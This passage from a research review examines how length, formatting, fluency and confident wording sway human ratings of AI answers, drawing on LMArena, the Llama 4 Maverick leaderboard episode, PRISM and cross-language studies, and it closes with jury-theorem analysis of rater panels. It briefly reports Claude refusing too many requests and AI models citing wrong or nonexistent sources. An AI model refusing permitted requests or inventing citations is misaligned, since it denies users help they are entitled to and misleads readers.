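Adjusting for length and formatting can also give a model too much credit. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentator read through GPT-4o mini's contests, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and noticed its distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plain, so a formula with terms for length and formatting but none for refusals may attribute to brevity the votes that Claude lost by not answering.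 LMSYS says it could add words typical of refusals as a feature.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for these votes ranked far above the public version. Meta released Maverick for anyone to download in April 2025 and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (wording quoted by a reader on the blog thezvi). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. The downloadable version was a different model, and after LMArena added it to the ranking, it stood 32nd as of 12 April.

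LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the requests, answers and votes. The Decoder reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

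The arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries at the time, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta had correctly labelled the model "Experimental" but had not said that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

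Style control moved the experimental version down three places, whereas the released version ranked thirty places lower. Part of the remaining gap may come from features that the original formula left out, such as emojis and flattery. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the formula to include the number of emojis and the tone, from very negative to very positive. But the released version may also have given less useful answers. The Decoder notes that models' scores often differ only slightly, so a modest loss of votes could lower a model by many places. The ranks alone do not show whether voters preferred worse answers.

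Meta may also have benefited from choosing among several versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the arena before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about two standard errors above its true strength, so publishing only the best score overstates a model's strength. If the variants differ in style, choosing the top scorer also selects the style that voters like best. The paper's experiments suggest that extra arena data can help a developer improve a model's results on a test drawn from the arena by up to 112% in relative terms, which the paper interprets as fitting the arena rather than improving the model in general.

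LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes parts of that paper as unsupported by evidence. Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, require a developer to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. The rules prevent a company from advertising one model with another's score, but the company can still tune the released model to please voters.

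### Smaller differences, and a French arena

The length effect looks much smaller in older preference data. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 pairs of answers that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. The answers raters chose were on average only 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer than those they rejected. The probability of being chosen rose only weakly with length.

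Raters may have favoured length even though the chosen answers were only three words longer on average, because in most pairs the two answers were about equally long. Suppose that 90% of pairs match in length, the other 10% differ by 100 words, and raters choose the longer answer in 65% of those. The chosen answers are then 0.1 × (65 − 35) = 3 words longer on average, despite a clear preference for length in the pairs that differ. These figures are invented, but Oprea and Bâra do report that most gaps were close to zero, with a few large ones. Arena pairs models from different companies, whose habits differ more, so its voters probably have more chances to choose by length.

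Some requests in HH-RLHF invite harmful advice, such as how to play a prank on an unpopular pupil, and raters may want a brief, careful answer to these. Mixing them with ordinary requests could conceal a stronger preference for length in the ordinary ones. Oprea and Bâra also gave a reward model length as an extra input, which raised its ability to tell chosen from rejected answers from 0.74 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure of toxic language raised it more, to 0.80. Length therefore helps to predict these raters' choices, but it is far from the main thing they responded to.

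Arena and HH-RLHF consist mostly of English text. The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, to collect judgments from French speakers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that by 7 February 2026 the arena had gathered more than 250,000 votes from unpaid visitors, who need no account, and that about 89% of its data was in French. Schools and universities use it widely. Since November 2025 it has published a ranking based on votes for whole conversations and reactions to single messages.

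Termignon and colleagues believe that reading answers side by side makes stylistic differences between models easier to notice, but their description of the ranking mentions Bradley–Terry models and no adjustment for style. They warn of distortions from the mix of requests, the user population and self-selection, but not from style, and call the positions indicative, not definitive. If French voters prefer longer answers, that preference will raise the rank of models that write them, as it does in Arena's ordinary ranking. The project publishes its conversations and votes, so researchers could add LMSYS's style terms and estimate the effect of length among French speakers.

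### Fluency at equal length

People may also respond to how easily a text reads, whatever its length. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency" and have found that people tend to judge information as truer or better when it is easier to process.

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how certain they were that plausible statements were true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements repeated in every session, true and false alike, and did not change for statements that appeared only once. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it can also be evidence, as when several people independently report the same thing. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz removed this second explanation by varying only the colour of statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", so that they were easy or hard to read against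 a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

A sentence's sound can have a similar effect. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as a more accurate account of human behaviour than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The advantage shrank when the experimenters warned participants to separate a saying's poetry from its content. So people can partly correct for fluency if they know about it, but raters of AI answers rarely get such a warning.

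Language models write fluently on almost any subject, and readers often prefer their text to human writing of the same length. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, collected 1,498 false claims about the pandemic and the articles in which professional fact-checkers had refuted them. They then asked GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to write articles on the same claims. The human articles averaged 765 words and the AI articles 335, so the comparison used only human articles of 250 to 400 words. In the 167 pairs this left, the human texts averaged 351 words and the AI texts 334.

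Ninety-nine adults in the United States each compared five pairs of articles without knowing that AI models had written half of them. They preferred the AI article in about 62% of ratings for clarity, and in about the same share for including the necessary information and for persuasiveness. They preferred the human article in about 30% of ratings for information and 29% for persuasiveness, and expressed no preference in the rest. Length cannot explain these preferences, since the AI articles were slightly shorter. Assertive wording is also an unlikely explanation, because the AI articles scored lower than the professionals' articles on an automated measure of certainty.

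Participants said that the AI articles were direct, stayed on the subject and kept a calm, neutral tone, while some of the human ones seemed scattered or angry. Yet standard readability formulas, which rely on the length of words and sentences, rated the AI articles as harder to read. Good organisation may make a text feel easy to read even when its words and sentences are longer.

Some of this preference may have been deserved. The researchers kept only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which were unusually short and may have been less thorough than average. Participants complained that some of them cited social media or other weak sources. But readers also gave the AI models credit for citing reputable organisations, even though some of those citations were wrong or did not exist. The models had also misjudged about 6% of the claims. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues did not check the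 articles for accuracy, and they say the preferences show only how appealing the texts were.

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, kept the subject matter closer to constant. They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 research papers, using prompts like those their colleagues used on their own writing, such as a request to polish the text. Twenty experts in the field then rated a sample of the originals and the improved versions. Overall, they found the improved versions easier to understand and more exciting, although many also expressed negative views of AI writing tools. So even experts reading about their own field respond to polish. However, clearer writing is better for most purposes, and the experts were not trying to find out which version was true.

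### Reasonable preferences

Defenders of arena rankings can argue that these preferences reflect good judgment. A longer answer often contains more information. Numbered steps help someone changing a tyre, and headings help readers find the paragraph they need. Arena's visitors also ask their own questions, so they know best what they wanted. Its developers have reported that visitors' votes agree well with expert raters' votes, but this supports the rankings only if style sways experts less.

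The length coefficient cannot settle the matter, because it mixes the effect of length with the effect of whatever comes with it. Suppose that votes respond to the quality of an answer with weight a and to length itself with weight b. If each extra unit of length brings on average δ units of extra quality, a formula that contains length but not quality will give a length coefficient of roughly

$$\gamma \approx b + a\delta$$

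The 0.249 could come entirely from aδ, in which case voters are rewarding better answers that happen to be longer. If longer answers are on average worse, δ is negative and voters' preference for length itself is stronger than 0.249. Arena's votes fit both cases equally well. Adding more style terms to the formula would not tell them apart, because the formula would still lack a measure of quality.

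Even b would not be entirely a mistake, because a tired reader may reasonably prefer a well-spaced answer to a dense one with the same content. The preference becomes an error when style changes a person's view of something it has no bearing on, most clearly whether an answer is true. The same voter can have good reasons to prefer a layout and still be misled by it about the facts.

### A test that separates taste from error

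Researchers can tell these cases apart by holding an answer's content fixed, varying its style, and comparing people's judgments with verified accuracy. For the question about women's votes, an experimenter would write a one-line answer and a three-paragraph, confident answer for both New Zealand and Finland. Some raters would compare the short New Zealand answer with the long Finland one, and others would compare the long New Zealand answer with the short Finland one. Raters who know or look up the truth will choose New Zealand both times, while raters who judge by style will choose the long answer both times.

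The experimenter needs to look at right and wrong answers separately, over many questions. Suppose raters accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the text is plain. If headings and lists raise these figures to 80% and 50%, formatting has made raters more trusting but no better at telling right from wrong, and they are mistaken to accept more of the wrong answers. If the figures become 80% and 30%, formatting has helped raters see what the answers claim, and they have good reason to like it. If both figures stay the same and raters still prefer the formatted version, their preference is a matter of taste.

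Formatting is easy to test this way, because an experimenter can add headings and bold text without changing a word. Length is harder to test, because lengthening an answer with repetition makes it unlike most answers people see, and adding true background changes its content. A workable compromise is to keep the answer to the question the same and vary the amount of supporting material.

Reber and Schwarz's experiment meets the conditions, though only for text colour and one-line statements. Among experiments with AI answers, Steyvers and colleagues' work on explanations comes closest to meeting them for length. People in it became more confident but judged no better, which resembles the rise to 80% and 50% in the example above. Kim and colleagues' experiment, which attached hedges to medical answers at random, meets the conditions for wording. Hosking and colleagues also checked accuracy,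 but their models wrote new text for each style, so the errors changed along with the tone.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji put known flaws into machine-written answers and had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare them. Answers with factual errors received more favourable ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. A low rating for a short answer can be reasonable, since the answer may leave out something the user needed. Marking answers down more for bad grammar than for factual errors is harder to defend if the raters wanted accuracy, because a grammatical slip usually leaves the facts intact.

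The evidence from ordinary preference data is weaker on this point. LMSYS, like Oprea and Bâra, shows only that longer answers win more often. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues held length constant, and Miletić and Falk held content roughly constant, but neither study compared people's judgments with the truth. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of AI models that stand in for human raters with more concrete measures of performance, and found no correlation. That result may not carry over to people.

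None of these studies applies the full test to headings, lists and bold text in AI answers, although these are the easiest features to vary. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but when Arena added sentiment to its style terms, it still described its analysis as observational. Randomised trials would show whether style itself wins votes, but they would need questions with known answers to show whether those votes were wrong.

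## Do raters in different countries and languages share these tendencies?

Many of the experiments described so far recruited native English speakers or residents of a few wealthy countries. If people elsewhere respond differently to length and confidence, a panel drawn from many countries could offset these tendencies. In studies comparing raters across countries or languages, the average rater mostly shows the same tendencies, but their strength varies between languages and varies a great deal between individuals. These studies measured which answers people liked or relied on, not whether people in different countries miss the same factual errors.

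### Ratings from people born in 75 countries

In November and December 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to AI models and score the answers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI system. They then held about six conversations, some on any subject they liked, some on their own values, and some on a topic that people in their country disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

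The same person scored several answers to the same message, so differences in how strict people are or how hard requests are don't affect comparisons between those scores. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort the ratings.

PRISM's sample is less global than its number of countries suggests. The researchers recruited through Prolific, whose workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. They set quotas for 33 countries but also added large census-matched samples from the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL*, a dataset project on national values, that the two census countries supplied over 40% of PRISM's participants. They count nine respondents from India, nine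 from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

### What raised the scores

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 participants, all of answers to opening messages. They measured twelve features of each answer's text, including its length, its lists and headings, its relevance to the message and any language typical of refusals. They then fitted an equation of this form:

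$$\text{score} = C + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + \dots + b_{12} f_{12} + M + P + \text{error}$$

C accounts for everything the answers in one conversation share, such as the person and the request. Each f is the amount of one feature, in standard deviations, and the matching b is the difference in points associated with one more standard deviation of that feature. M adjusts for the model that wrote the answer, P for the answer's position on the screen, and the error is whatever remains.

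Length had the largest of the twelve coefficients. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the message came next at 3.69 points, lists and headings added 1.93, and refusal language lowered scores by 2.14. The best and worst scores in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so length accounts for only a modest part of any one choice, but its effect is in the same direction across thousands of choices.

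The equation includes a term for each model, so the length effect is not just a result of better models writing longer answers. Chen and colleagues also looked at later messages in each conversation, where participants scored two answers from the same model. The longer answer still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation.

After each conversation, participants also rated their preferred answer on several qualities, and they tended to rate it as more "factual and informative" the longer it was than the rejected answers. The association was small (0.09 on a standardised scale) but among the strongest for any feature. The number of figures and proper names per 100 words, which Chen and colleagues had intended as a measure of factual content, had almost no association with the same rating (0.01).

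This resembles the pattern in which people mistake length for accuracy, but PRISM cannot establish that. The survey combined "factual" and "informative" in one statement, longer answers are often more informative, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. The length limit also makes it more plausible that raters were rewarding useful content. The median answer had 57 words, slightly over the limit, and at that size an extra sentence may well contain something the reader needed. As with Arena's votes, the 5.56 points combine any preference for length itself with any preference for the better content that comes with it. The result also cannot show how raters would choose between answers of 200 and 600 words, which are closer to what current models write.

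### Most people reward length, but not everyone

Some people may prefer shorter answers even if raters on average prefer longer ones. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the weight on length varies between participants. The average weight was 0.23, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer scored 0.23 of a participant's own standard deviation higher. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants.

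A weight of zero is 0.23/0.17, or about 1.35, standard deviations below the average. If individual weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people have a negative weight and would favour the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. Another 9% would weight length more than twice as heavily as the average person. These percentages are calculated from the two published figures and are not results from Chen and colleagues. They depend heavily on the estimated standard deviation. If it were actually 0.10, only about 1% of people would prefer shorter answers.

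The spread is hard to measure because each participant held only about six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average across the features. Their main statistical model still gave clear evidence of stable differences between people, and simulations showed that correlations this low are expected with so few conversations. A second method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the differences for length.

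Participants' comments are better evidence that some people do want shorter answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. A program that searched the comments found that 7% of participants asked for a shorter answer at least once, and 24% asked for a longer one at least once. Both figures are underestimates, since a comparison with a human coder suggested that the program found only about a fifth of such requests. The answers were also unusually short, so the three-to-one ratio reflects the 50-word limit as much as participants' taste.

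### Background is a poor guide to who prefers what

If the people who dislike long answers were concentrated in particular countries, age groups or professions, a rater's background would help predict their choices. Chen and colleagues tested this by predicting which of two answers a participant would score higher, for participants whose data had not been used to build the general model. The general model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding demographics and experience with AI systems lowered this by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85).

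Extra information can make predictions worse because a model given many weak signals also fits chance patterns that do not recur in new data. The result therefore suggests that raters' backgrounds do little to predict these choices, at least in a sample of this size. Information about individual raters was not much more useful. The largest gain from any kind of personal information was 0.13 percentage points, and PRISM-X, a follow-up that trained models on ratings from 530 returning participants, found only marginal gains over pooled ratings.

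This test covered choices in general, not each country's length preference, and PRISM is too small to measure that preference reliably for most countries. It has only nine respondents from India. Even if we knew each person's weight on length exactly, the Indian average would be uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction (1.96 × 0.17/√9), roughly half the overall average of 0.23. The actual uncertainty is much larger, because six conversations give little information about one person's weight. The data would look much the same whether the Indian average were zero or twice the overall average.

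The original PRISM analysis by Kirk and colleagues did find that model rankings differed by region. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Some may come from the topics people raised. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region, and models differ in how well they handle controversial topics.

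Raters can also rank models differently even if they equally prefer longer answers, because they may disagree about which model is friendlier or more evasive. Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers scored higher, but length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation came from other factors, on which regions could differ.

### Confident wording in four languages

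PRISM contains conversations in English, so it cannot show how people respond to confident wording in their first language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese), all of whom reported advanced proficiency.

The task was based on the trivia game with Marvin, in which people decide from the opening words of a reply whether to rely on it. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language. In each language, five openings were strongly confident, fifteen moderately confident, five hedged and five plain. Three crowd workers per language rated the certainty of each phrase beforehand, so the categories reflect how readers of that language understand the wording, not a literal translation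 from English.

In all four languages, people relied on strongly confident openings more than on hedged or moderate ones. They relied on the strongly confident openings 55% of the time in French and up to 79% in Japanese. The table shows these rates alongside the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong on a multiple-choice exam in each language.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
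|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times people relied on strongly confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two rates | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often those answers are wrong. They call the result "overreliance risk", and it is nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones, which is reasonable when they see only the opening words. But the reliance rates come from questions about capital cities and the error rates from exam questions. The measure also covers only strongly worded answers, and readers of Japanese see fewer of these because GPT-4o's Japanese answers were mostly hedged.

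The English figure in the table averages all three groups of bilinguals, so the differences between columns mix the effect of language with differences between speakers. Comparing each group with itself separates the two. German speakers relied less on strongly confident wording in German than in English, whereas French speakers treated expressions of certainty roughly the same in both languages. The eleven-point gap between French and English in the table is therefore probably largely due to who took part. Only Japanese speakers relied more on strong, moderate and hedged openings alike in their own language than in English.

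Differences between experiments can be as large as differences between languages. In the earlier trivia game by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, people relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% for English here. The two games used different participants and phrases. So it is hard to interpret a rate of 79% in one language and 62% in another unless the same people provided both.

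### Why hedges protect Japanese readers less

A hedge signals doubt to a reader only if speakers use it mainly when they are unsure. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, even when they have little doubt, whereas English and French speakers more often choose moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure". A Japanese reader may therefore take a phrase meaning "I think" as ordinary politeness or style.

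Invented figures show how this works. Suppose that half of all answers come from speakers who are unsure, and that unsure speakers hedge 90% of the time in both languages. In English, speakers who are sure hedge 30% of the time, and in Japanese 60%. The probability that a hedged answer comes from an unsure speaker is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

in English. Replacing 0.3 with 0.6 gives 0.60 for Japanese. The same words, faithfully translated, carry less of a warning, and a sensible reader will rely on them more often.

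GPT-4o largely followed each language's usual way of expressing certainty. When Rathi and colleagues prompted it to express its certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were hedges, while strongly confident wording made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Japanese participants gave hedges less weight, however, which offsets at least some of the benefit of seeing more of them. A rule such as "hedge when unsure", tuned on English speakers, would therefore protect Japanese users less.

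The explanation fits the data, but Rathi and colleagues did not test it separately. The categories also differ slightly between languages. Crowd workers classed the Japanese for "I think it is X" as a hedge, while French and German workers classed the equivalent phrases as moderately confident. Agreement among workers was only moderate, at 0.37 in Japanese and 0.45 in English, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If some Japanese "hedges" are closer to what workers in other languages classed as moderately confident, that would be a simpler explanation for part of the extra reliance on them. It would not explain the higher reliance on strongly confident Japanese wording. Custom may explain that, since a speaker who drops the usual hedges in Japanese presumably has strong grounds for doing so.

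The results for confident wording are therefore consistent with a shared tendency that local custom strengthens or weakens. Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of this part of the study because the models rarely produced hedges in it. They also tested only languages with a lot of training text, and all their participants read English well. People who have spent years reading English may have absorbed its conventions, which could make the languages look more alike than they are.

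### AI-written morals in fourteen languages

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, covered many more languages but studied a less factual judgment, the moral of a story. They took plot summaries of novels from 14 countries and machine-translated each into 14 languages, including Arabic, Hebrew, Hungarian, Japanese and Portuguese. They asked readers of each language to write a one-sentence moral, then compared these with morals that AI models wrote for the same summaries.

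In a separate survey, readers from the same language backgrounds chose between two morals for a story. Across more than 2,100 choices on five stories, they preferred morals by GPT-4o to human ones in every condition, even when the human moral was written for the same story by someone who shared the reader's country and language. Readers also clearly favoured morals written for the story over morals written for another, and slightly favoured human morals from their own culture over those from elsewhere.

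Wu and Piper suggest that readers may have preferred the AI system's morals for their fluency, but they did not test this, and they name the generality of the morals and readers' own moral preferences as other possible explanations. All the morals in the survey went through the same stages of machine translation, which probably removed some differences in wording. GPT-4o's morals also tended to express widely shared values such as security and benevolence, which are easy to accept in any country. A reader might therefore choose "justice matters" over a more unusual lesson without being impressed by the prose.

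To keep AI-written text out of the human data, the researchers replaced about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled AI output. This may have enlarged the gap. If some of those morals came from people who simply write in that style, the remaining ones were less like the morals readers turned out to prefer. The 2,100 choices also average only about 150 per language, divided among several conditions, so the survey shows a common direction but could easily miss a country where the preference is weak or absent.

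A story has no single correct moral, so preferring the AI version is not an error. But Wu and Piper's survey found a liking for AI-written text in many languages, including several that PRISM barely covers. The survey cannot show whether the quality people like in this text also makes false answers attractive, but if it does, recruiting raters from many countries would not protect a rating project.

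### Values vary, mostly within countries

Country differences are easier to find when people judge an answer's values instead of its style. Agarwal and colleagues used the Integrated Values Survey, a set of interviews with nationally representative samples in 92 countries about subjects such as family, work and religion. From one person's answers, a simple statistical model could identify which of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) the person came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

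In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters from different countries also choose different AI answers. They recruited representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose among four answers in their own language. Three of the answers deliberately differed in the values they expressed. Some sets ranged from traditional to secular values, and others from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

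People disagreed widely, but mostly within countries. In all five countries, preferences centred roughly on the balanced answers, with a substantial share of people on every side. Zhang and colleagues report that the two value dimensions did not explain significant variation between countries on these requests. This is surprising because researchers derived the dimensions from differences in a worldwide survey of values.

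The two findings are compatible because small differences on many questions can add up. Suppose two countries differ by only 0.4 standard deviations on each of 40 independent questions. Guessing a person's country from one question would succeed about 58% of the time. Combining all 40 gives a separation of 0.4 × √40, or about 2.5 standard deviations, and the guess would succeed about 90% of the time. The two populations would still largely overlap on each question. A rater choosing between two answers about a holiday is closer to the one-question case.

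Wu and Piper found a similar pattern in the morals people drew from stories. Two morals for the same story scored about 0.42 on a measure of similarity in meaning when their writers used different languages, and only 0.011 higher when they shared a language, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Knowing that two people come from the same country therefore does little to predict whether they will draw the same lesson, and most of the variety lies between individuals.

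Zhang and colleagues also asked 21 models to answer the same everyday requests and found that the answers nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. When they sampled four answers from one model, 60 to 80% of the sets contained none expressing the traditional or security-minded alternative. This affects any comparison of raters, because raters who want such an answer must choose among the others when none is offered, and raters with quite different values will appear to agree.

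Raters' choice of style could be limited in a similar way. If every model writes long, confident, neatly formatted answers, people who would prefer two plain sentences rarely get the chance to choose them. PRISM had the opposite problem because it limited answer length, so nobody could choose a truly long answer. Apparent agreement between countries may therefore depend partly on what the models offered. To give raters a wider range of values, Zhang and colleagues prompt one model to write four deliberately different answers at once, which raised the share of sets containing traditional answers from 15% to 60%. The same method could be applied to style by offering each rater the same content in a range of lengths and tones.

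### What "near-universal" can mean

Calling a tendency near-universal could mean that almost every person has it, that it is equally strong everywhere, or that the average person in every country has it. The evidence rules out equal strength, because the same Japanese–English bilinguals relied on AI answers more in one language than in the other.

The PRISM estimates suggest that roughly nine in ten people in a mostly Western, entirely English-speaking sample lean towards longer answers, subject to the uncertainties already described. Rathi and colleagues tested confident wording in four languages, and raters leaned towards it on average in each. The best-supported claim is therefore that raters lean the same way on average. This is also the claim that matters most for a panel of raters, because adding a country where people are half as impressed by confidence weakens the panel's lean but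 does not reverse it.

If the 9% who may prefer shorter answers live mostly in a few countries, recruiting more raters there would change what a panel rewards. If they are spread across every population, country quotas would not increase their share of the panel, and developers would have to select individuals by their rating habits instead. Demographic data did not improve predictions in PRISM, which favours the second possibility, but the evidence is weak because most countries had few participants.

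None of these comparisons experimentally varied how easily a text reads or whether it agrees with the user, so they don't show whether raters across countries respond similarly to processing fluency or sycophancy. A shared preference also can't be called a shared bias without a check on accuracy. The strongest direct evidence would come from giving raters in many countries the test that separates preference from error.

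Several large populations have little or no part in the evidence on length and confident wording:

- **People who do not read English.** PRISM's participants all spoke it, as did all the bilinguals in Rathi and colleagues' study. Wu and Piper and Zhang and colleagues did survey people in their own languages, but on story morals and values.
- **Speakers of Mandarin and of languages with little online text.** Rathi and colleagues say that the risks in such languages may differ from those they measured.
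- **Most of South Asia, Africa and Latin America.** PRISM includes some people from these regions, but too few from most countries for separate estimates. Agarwal and colleagues could not recruit enough people on Prolific in Malaysia or Zimbabwe even for a small evaluation.
- **People outside online survey platforms.** Those with poor internet access, little schooling or no interest in paid online tasks may read confident text differently, in either direction.
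- **Contractors who rate answers for AI companies.** They learn from instructions and feedback on the job, which the participants in PRISM did not receive, and their judgments have a more direct effect on the models.

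## What does pooling many raters correct, and what does it leave in place?

If raters in most countries lean the same way, a larger or more varied panel may be no more accurate than a small one, and it can be less accurate. A majority vote leaves the shared bias in place and can make a wrong result more likely. Most of the mathematics behind this concerns juries and forecasters, but it applies to any group that judges a question with a correct answer.

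### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result on majority voting in 1785, and *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its modern form. The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers), and its probability of being right approaches 1.

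The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. In a long run of tosses, the share of heads settles near the coin's true probability of heads, and if that is above one half, heads will almost surely be in the majority. Write q for the probability that one rater picks the wrong answer. The probability that most of n raters pick it is

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

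With q = 0.4, a majority of 11 raters errs about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

By the same formula, pooling makes errors more likely when q is above one half. With q = 0.6, a majority of 11 errs about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%, so a single rater, who errs 60% of the time, is more accurate. In the example about votes for women, 70 of 100 raters chose Finland. If each new rater also has a 70% chance of choosing it, a panel of 11 will pick Finland about 92% of the time.

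Few raters are wrong 60% of the time in general, but *Jury Theorems* points out that competence depends on the type of question. Someone who is usually right about guilt and innocence may be usually wrong when a lying witness seems honest. Similarly, a rater may be right on most pairs of answers but wrong on most pairs in which the false answer is longer and more confident. On those pairs, adding raters makes the pooled judgment more likely to be wrong.

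### When every rater reads the same text

Condorcet's theorem also needs independence, which is hard to obtain even when raters never see each other's choices. They still share things such as the text, the language they read it in and the ideas they bring to it, which *Jury Theorems* calls common causes. A common cause that misleads one rater probably misleads others too, so their errors coincide.

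Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, modeled jurors who all see the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. One might read a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt. These differences cancel in a large jury, and the majority comes to agree with an ideal observer, who interprets the available evidence as well as possible. But the evidence itself can mislead, as when the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

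Raters who look nothing up have only the text of the two answers as evidence. Suppose the better reading of that text points to the right answer on 90% of questions, and each rater independently arrives at that reading 75% of the time. A single rater is then right on 70% of questions (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), and a majority of 11 is right on about 87%. A very large panel is right on 90%, which removes two thirds of the single rater's errors. But on the 10% of questions where the better reading points to the wrong answer, the panel of 11 is wrong about 97% of the time, compared with 75% for a single rater.

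This limit is optimistic for AI answers because Dietrich and List assume that each juror interprets any given evidence correctly more often than not. If most raters give confident wording too much weight, they will also misjudge some answers whose problems a careful reader would have spotted.

*Jury Theorems* presents a more general result that allows for this. It assumes that voters' chances of being right vary with the circumstances and are more often above one half than below it. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability of circumstances in which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability of circumstances in which they are equally likely to be either.

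New evidence can raise the limit on a panel's reliability. Dietrich and List contrast their jury with one in which each juror has a separate, independent item of evidence. Condorcet's theorem does apply to that second kind of jury. A rater who looks up when New Zealand women got the vote adds evidence from outside the two answers. But if every rater consults the same web page, that page becomes part of the shared evidence, and the panel can be no more reliable than the page.

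### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Researchers can estimate the error correlation in a panel when they know the correct answers. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991 working paper; published as an article in 1992) extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes. The result, summarised in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), gives conditions on voters' average competence and overall dependence under which a majority still outperforms the average voter. Strong positive correlation can stop the majority's accuracy from approaching certainty as the group grows, while negative correlation, where one voter's error makes another's less likely, can raise the majority's accuracy.

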